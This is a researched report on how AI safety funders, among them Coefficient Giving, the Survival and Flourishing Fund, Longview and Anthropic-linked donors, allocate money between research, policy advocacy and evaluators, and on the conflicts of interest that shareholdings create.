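In July 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney to build up its policy work. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he took charge of US AI policy, the organisation's economic growth fund and its relations with government. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on science, immigration and AI and received early support from Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser helped recruit him and kept responsibility for international policy.

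Watney is hiring "policy entrepreneurs" as well as grantmakers, which suggests a more active role in Washington. But he described the job as making sure there are well-tested ideas and thoughtful people to debate them. His appointment gives Coefficient Giving more political experience without committing it to fund campaigns.

Funding has since grown much faster. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research received more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on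 AI progress, received $68 million over three.

Coefficient Giving justified the rush by saying that transformative AI might arrive within a few years and that organisations that grow now will be better able to use new donors' money later. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving gave $10 million to an institute intended to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. In September 2026 it also opened *Project Tailwind*, a search for people to start ambitious AI safety projects.

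All the AI grants named in the announcement are for technical research or public data. Policy comes up mainly through Watney's appointment, so it is too early to tell whether his budget will grow as fast as funding for that other work.

### Advocates who wanted a larger share

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small 501(c)(4) group that lobbied Congress for binding AI safety laws. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that it would close within 30 days unless it raised more money, and it did close.

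CAIP wanted a law requiring private audits of the most advanced models, with a small government office that could block a model if its audit was inadequate. Companies can currently refuse outside evaluation or limit what evaluators see, and Green-Lowe argued that this leaves evaluators with little bargaining power. If he is right, such a law would also make funders' grants to evaluators more valuable.

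CAIP held 406 congressional meetings in under two years with an average of about six full-time staff. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. CAIP was the only group listed as endorsing a bill to improve checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe blamed the lack of new laws on an unusually unproductive Congress, which is plausible, but there is still better evidence that CAIP gained access to Congress than that it got results.

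In later posts he estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and listed policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted in detail. He thought funders preferred research because most of their staff had research backgrounds. He reviewed the careers of staff at five AI safety funders and counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 political experts, treating people with limited political experience as fractions of an expert. These figures make a bias toward research plausible, but they don't show how many good advocacy proposals the funders turned down or what the right ratio would be.

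Green-Lowe said the funders told him only that other opportunities looked better. A former CAIP employee partly blamed CAIP, which he said had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lost two of its founding team early. He had also heard that funders worry about advocacy making AI a partisan issue, locking in a bad law or using up officials' limited time. He thought such risks justified a higher bar for advocacy than for research, but not one as high as the funders had set.

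Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, agreed that a lack of political will is the greatest barrier to reducing the risks. But he argued that most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. His examples included export controls on chips, the draft European code of practice for AI models and the companies' scaling policies. This is a good argument against relying on publicity, but a weaker one against CAIP, which did much of its work in private meetings with congressional staff.

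Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has a broader complaint. Her group campaigns for an international halt to building the most powerful AI until people know how to make it safe. She says Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for refusing to explore a pause, and she attributes the refusal to its ties with Anthropic. She also argues that a campaign for a halt can succeed even if no halt happens, because it makes weaker rules look moderate.

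PauseAI US is a charity, so the legal limits on lobbying would not have stopped a foundation from giving it general support. It also costs little to run, with three staff and a planned 2026 budget of $440,000. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant for raising public awareness, equal to nearly half that budget.

Muehlhauser denies that his team protects the companies. He says the companies are creating enormous risks, that people at his grantees criticise them too rarely, and that organisations he has supported regularly propose rules nearly all the companies oppose. This answers the charge of loyalty to the industry fairly well, but it does not explain why Open Philanthropy would not explore a pause. Some of Elmore's readers thought her hostility towards other AI safety supporters was driving away potential allies, and a funder might share that concern.

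### Good Ventures' concern for its reputation

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It also decided not to expand into new causes for the time being, which ruled out research on whether AI systems could have moral status, a cause Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. Good Ventures said it wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies because its leaders had limited time and energy.

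Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, thought "limited capacity" was a euphemism and that Good Ventures was avoiding work that might embarrass Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He argued that strange ideas had attracted many of the field's best people and some of its other large donors, and that cutting them off would make everyone more cautious. He had a stake because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding his organisation's work outside LessWrong.

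Moskovitz replied to him and agreed that some grants had drawbacks beyond the money spent, but thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description. Each controversial grant also used up attention, energy and political influence, and he had less of these to spare than money. He hoped other donors would take on some of the work and the criticism that came with it.

The dispute mattered for policy because Good Ventures had also told Open Philanthropy that it did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI advocacy. In January 2025 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation. Republicans took control of the White House and both houses of Congress that month, so it was a bad time to have few conservative grantees.

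Muehlhauser replied that other donors had millions, perhaps tens of millions, of dollars available for conservative groups, but that he had found few good proposals in years of searching. Habryka doubted this, and thought the largest funder's known reluctance discouraged people from starting such groups. Both could be right, because that reluctance could explain why Muehlhauser found so few good proposals.

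They also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka put Good Ventures' share of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced at about 95%, though he conceded that it might be much lower in AI policy. By 2025 other donors provided more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed across all causes. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to funding, case by case, research on AI's moral status and a wider range of right-of-centre policy grants. This change confirms that its preferences had previously ruled out some grants, as Habryka had said.

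### Objections to the funder's influence in Washington

Critics outside the field thought Open Philanthropy had too much political influence. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, including some in the offices of senators writing AI bills. Fortune (2023) called the influence covert, and in the same month Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, linked most of the capital's new AI think tanks to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

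The computer scientists Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Politico that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Raji also expected that a licensing system for advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Both companies had ties to Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board at the time. Tim Stretton, who worked on congressional oversight at a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had a policy interest.

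Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated the organisation and said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups building less dangerous models. Their effect would depend on how legislators wrote them, and Politico found that many experts disagreed with him. Levine and Horizon's director pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for congressional fellows.

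The complaint about transparency is harder to answer. Both organisations said they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it also promised ideological diversity. A funder can influence policy by choosing whom to train, even if it never tells them what to write. Publishing who pays each fellow would at least let legislators take the funding into account.

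The publicity may also have made it harder for advocates to raise money. One government relations specialist who supported CAIP suggested that coverage like Politico's had made well-known donors more nervous about funding federal policy work.

In September 2026, senior Trump administration figures were attacking effective altruism, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Two days later, Gold (2026) described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*. Crozier (2026) made a related charge about who backs organisations that warn of AI's dangers in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

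The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the Pentagon official Emil Michael called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, saw the campaign as an attempt to discredit fears about AI before they could lead to legislation. The officials she quoted attacked the movement but did not name Coefficient Giving.

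In 2023, Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared that effective altruists would distract Congress from the rules AI companies most needed. The administration had nearly the opposite fear, that they would bring in too many rules. Coefficient Giving cannot satisfy both by adjusting its mix of grants. Funding research would not protect it much from criticism either, since Politico in 2023 mainly criticized think tanks and fellowships, the kinds of grantee that advocates consider too cautious.

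Forlini reported that public opposition to AI appeared to grow after the campaign began, and cited a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

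## The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview and donors with Anthropic shares

Jaan Tallinn, who pays for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, divides his money among recommenders who disagree about whether to favor engagement with AI companies or policy advocacy, and he leaves much of that decision to them. The fund publishes most of their choices.

### How the S-process works

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Applicants normally begin by asking for a speculation grant, a quick payment that also guarantees them a full evaluation. The rest goes roughly as follows, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*:

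1. Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do for an applicant at each level of funding.
2. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their estimates.
3. Tallinn makes the same kind of estimate about the recommenders, deciding how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
4. Software simulates the spending. The recommenders take turns, and each gives to whichever applicant has the highest remaining value by their own estimates, until the money runs out.
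5. Tallinn looks at the result and can change it, including by funding applicants the process did not favour.

Suppose three recommenders each direct $100,000. Two of them think a dollar does 8 units of good at an evaluator and none at a protest group, while the third puts the evaluator at 4 and the protest group at 10. A committee that averaged these scores would give all $300,000 to the evaluator, which averages 6.7 to the protest group's 3.3. Under the S-process, the protest group gets $100,000 because the third recommender can give it a full share. The fund intends this, and says the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. It does allocate a small part of the money through a simulated recommender that uses everyone's average estimates. In 2025 that part was $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total.

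A single panel can provide most of the money a group receives from the fund. The fund recommended $54,000 in 2024 and $1.6 million in 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Nearly all of the 2025 money came from the three recommenders on the "Freedom Track", one of two small panels that work alongside a main panel of six. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was on the main panel that year, but it gave MIRI only $46,000.

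Recommenders have little time to assess applications. Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, reports that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications and that the fund expected about 30 hours of work from each recommender, or about nine minutes per application. He has sometimes worked several times as many hours and still felt short of time. Another critic complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the recommenders divided the work badly and lacked information about particular organisations. With so little time, recommenders probably rely heavily on what they already know about an applicant, so changing the panel may change the grants a lot.

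### What the 2025 round funded

The table sorts some of the 2025 recommendations by each recipient's main work.

| Type of work | Recipients counted | Recommended | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy advocacy | AI Policy Institute, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Secure AI Project | $3.31 million | 10% |
| Policy research | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, Foundation for American Innovation, GovAI, Oxford China Policy Lab, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $4.16 million | 12% |
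| Public pressure | AI Lab Watch, OAISIS (which supports whistleblowers) | $0.62 million | 2% |
| Company-facing work | FAR AI, METR | $1.47 million | 4% |

MIRI is not in the table because it mixes research with campaigning. Counting it as advocacy would raise the first row to $4.91 million, or 14%. Much of the remaining money was for technical research, forecasting and biosecurity.

Advocacy's share was about the same in 2024, at 11%. The Action Fund's recommendation fell by half that year, while the AI Policy Institute's rose from $142,000 to $1.64 million. The fund also recommended $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy, the lobbying group that closed in 2025. Judging by the available records, Tallinn's fund gives advocacy a much larger share than Coefficient Giving does, but $3.3 million is still a small sum for national politics. In 2025 it also recommended $777,000 for the Foundation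 for American Innovation, which Good Ventures had reportedly stopped funding.

About 78% of the money for FAR AI and METR was in matching pledges, which they can collect only by raising money from other donors. None of the four advocacy groups' money came with that condition. Applicants chose whether to accept matching pledges, so the difference does not show that the Survival and Flourishing Fund trusted advocates more. But to collect the pledges, the two evaluators must find other donors at a time when many of the new donors have made their money from AI companies.

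### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, helped develop the fund's software. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a platform that offers a similar process to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year. Funders can pick projects themselves or follow evaluators they trust. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if other funders matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million.

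When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Say one has $3 million to give and would fund a project up to $100,000, while the other has $1 million and would go up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller funder pays the last $50,000 alone.

Unlike the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons has no separate panels, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their field. It plans a round every three months. It can send money to 501(c)(4) groups, which makes it practical for donors who want to pay for lobbying. No funder can block another's grant, so Tallinn can still use the platform to pay for a campaign that Moskovitz thinks would use up too much of his attention or political influence.

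The platform may make it harder for outsiders to see what donors support. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders choose whether to publish their grants, so it may be impossible to compile a table like the one above for the platform's rounds. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them. This pays them properly for difficult work, but it gives them a reason to keep wealthy funders happy. An evaluator who wanted business from Anthropic's staff might hesitate to recommend a campaign against Anthropic. Habryka also has a stake, since he runs the platform, evaluates grants on it and leads a nonprofit for which Tallinn's fund recommended $1.3 million in 2025.

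### Why Tallinn invests in companies he wants to restrict

Tallinn's published priorities lean towards restricting AI. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of funders in the field, lists certification for data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling rules, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also wants to fund controls built into computer chips and positive uses of AI, such as tools that improve human thinking.

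He nevertheless invests in AI companies, and he led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. A critic who discussed this with him online conceded that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists anyway. Those investors would have been less likely to spend their profits on safety or to urge Anthropic's executives to be careful.

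The critic objected that investing in a company signals approval of it and may make it socially harder for the investor to criticise it in public. Tallinn agreed, and the signal had made him hesitate at the time. He had discussed it with Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. But he does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest, though he allows that a difference may still emerge. This defence is modest and depends on a counterfactual that nobody can check. It is also strongest if his money made little difference to Anthropic, in which case it probably gave him little influence there either.

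The critic also asked whether Tallinn would publish his concerns about a start-up before investing in it, so that prospective employees could consider them. Tallinn replied that he has almost never worried that a start-up outside AI would do more harm than good, and that this is why investors tend to dismiss the risks of AI. He didn't say whether he would publish his concerns.

One critic called Tallinn's priorities too soft. The critic thought companies would find loopholes in complicated schemes such as speed limits, and suggested funding local campaigns against new data centres. Tallinn said his list of priorities was more than a year old and badly needed an update.

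Tallinn has funded Anthropic's critics despite owning shares in the company. The 2025 recommendations included MIRI and AI Lab Watch, which rates Anthropic along with its competitors. The S-process may partly explain this, because the recommenders who favoured those groups were spending Tallinn's money without necessarily sharing his investments. But he still decides how much to defer to each recommender, and he can change the final grants.

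### Longview's private advice

Longview Philanthropy publishes far less about its choices. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded it in 2018. Most of the money it moves comes from the donors it advises, but it also runs its own funds, including a Frontier AI Fund and a Digital Minds Fund. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $522,000 for Longview itself.

Longview directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that a running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and estimates from this that Longview will move about $350 million over the year. If that is right, Longview will direct roughly ten times as much as Tallinn's fund.

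Longview does not appear to have publicly compared policy advocacy with company engagement or explained how it would divide a donor's money between them, though it may have done so in private recommendations. Its clients can also refuse its recommendations, a constraint Tallinn does not face. If clients dislike politics, Longview may learn to offer them fewer political grants, and outsiders would see only the grants the clients accepted.

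### The money tied to Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At that valuation, 5% of the company would be worth $75 billion.

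The founders' pledge may be worth more. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cited an estimate that each founder held about 1.8% of the company, which put their combined pledge at $37.8 billion. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, an AI news site, and Longview has given money to its publisher. If the founders still held the same percentages at the listing, the pledge would be worth about $150 billion. New share issues have probably reduced those percentages since, so the figure is likely lower.

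These sums depend on a share price that could fall, and rich people often take years to start giving on a large scale. Much of the money may also go to global health or other causes. Even so, if the founders gave 1% of $150 billion to AI safety in one year, that $1.5 billion would be more than all the funders in this field together gave in 2025.

Dustin Moskovitz, who founded Good Ventures with Cari Tuna, was also an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 he and Tuna reportedly moved a stake worth $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. This removes most of their personal reason to want a high share price, but they still have a charitable one, because if the shares pay for future grants, a law that cut Anthropic's value would also cut the grant budget.

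Coefficient Giving has set a stricter rule for its own new investments. Any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies will normally go straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). This is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work independent, since neither it nor Good Ventures would then have a financial interest in the companies it funds. The foundation gains if those companies do well, but it has no say over AI grants. The rule covers future equity, so it does not seem to apply to the older Anthropic stake.

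### How shares could bias grants

A shareholder can favour Anthropic without meaning to. Regulation that seems reasonable to people who work there may seem extreme, or far too weak, to people who don't. Donors also tend to fund people they know, and many Anthropic employees have friends at AI safety nonprofits. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, has said its employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review its safety claims. Under Anthropic's policy, such reviewers should have no financial interest in the company.

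Applicants may also adjust their plans to suit donors. A think tank that expects half its budget to come from Anthropic's staff can drop a project critical of the company before any donor hears of it. The funder's records would not show this influence, because nobody would have refused a grant.

Transformer expected evaluators, alignment researchers and groups developing practical rules to benefit from the new money, and groups such as PauseAI and MIRI to receive little of it. PauseAI US already blames Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic for a past refusal of funding. But donors could give in the way Transformer expected without any financial bias. Someone who believes Anthropic is the most careful AI company has a reason to work there, keep its shares and oppose a halt to AI development. Grants that suit Anthropic would therefore be as consistent with sincere belief as with self-interest.

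Changes in what people own would provide better evidence. Now that Anthropic is public, some employees will sell most of their shares and others will keep them. If the two groups gave to similar causes before the listing, and only those who kept their shares then stopped supporting strict regulation, owning shares would be a likely cause. Researchers would still have to consider that people may sell because they have lost faith in the company.

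Rejected proposals would also help show whether owning Anthropic shares biases a funder's grants. A funder with shares might support a critical investigation of OpenAI and turn down an equally good one of Anthropic. One such case could be chance, but a series of them would be hard to explain that way. Funders rarely publish what they reject, and without some record of it, critics cannot prove bias and funders can do little to rebut the charge. Funders could, however, let an outside auditor read the applications in confidence.

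### Which donations evaluators refuse

Suspected bias would do the most damage to outside evaluators, and their rules on donations vary widely. METR told Transformer that it does not take money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it is usually stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from AI company employees. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses donations from AI companies and their employees.

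METR's rule is stricter than most, but it still lets METR take money from Tallinn's fund, because he is neither an Anthropic executive nor an employee. A rule that also excluded large shareholders would remove this link to Anthropic, but it would rule out several of the field's biggest donors. METR might then have to shrink or look for government money, which brings its own pressures. Groups without a published rule could at least name their large donors and say which of them own shares in companies the groups assess.

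A grantee's financial connection to Anthropic can be indirect. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face break-in, depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, whose main donors reportedly put an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. People with a financial connection to Anthropic therefore partly funded an investigation of OpenAI, its competitor. There is no evidence that this affected Redwood's findings. Any bias could go either way, since Redwood might be harsh on OpenAI to please its donors or gentle in the hope of being invited back.

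The conflict would have been more direct if OpenAI had paid for the investigation. Stan also pointed out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. A fall in AI shares could shrink evaluators' budgets just when companies were cutting costs and had most reason to neglect safety. Coefficient Giving could reduce that risk by funding evaluators several years in advance, or by keeping the money for them in assets unrelated to AI.

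### Anthropic's own money for policy advocacy

Anthropic has also become a large funder of policy advocacy. It gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and works with both parties, and announced another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). The $40 million total is about twelve times what Tallinn's fund recommended for the four advocacy groups in 2025.

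Anthropic says it wants governments to check companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules and be able to block a model that could cause a catastrophe. Those rules would bind Anthropic too, which counts against the idea that a company pays only for advocacy that suits its business. But other parts of its programme suit it very well. Tighter export controls on chips and action against competitors who copy American models by training on their answers could both hold back its Chinese competitors. Public First Action would show more independence if it backed a bill that Anthropic opposed.

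The group's opponents included Leading the Future, a political committee that set out to discourage AI regulation. It started with more than $100 million from donors such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), which also appeared in Transformer, reported that the committee was struggling by October 2026. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving to the other side. So people whose wealth depends on AI companies will sometimes fund advocacy for regulation, though these donations do not show whether they would fund advocacy for a halt.

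Anthropic says Public First Action cannot use either gift to influence an election. Hashim and Irwin reported that Public First, which they describe as Anthropic-backed, gave another $3 million in October to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress. That money may have come from other donors, which would meet Anthropic's condition. But when Anthropic pays for a group's public education work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.
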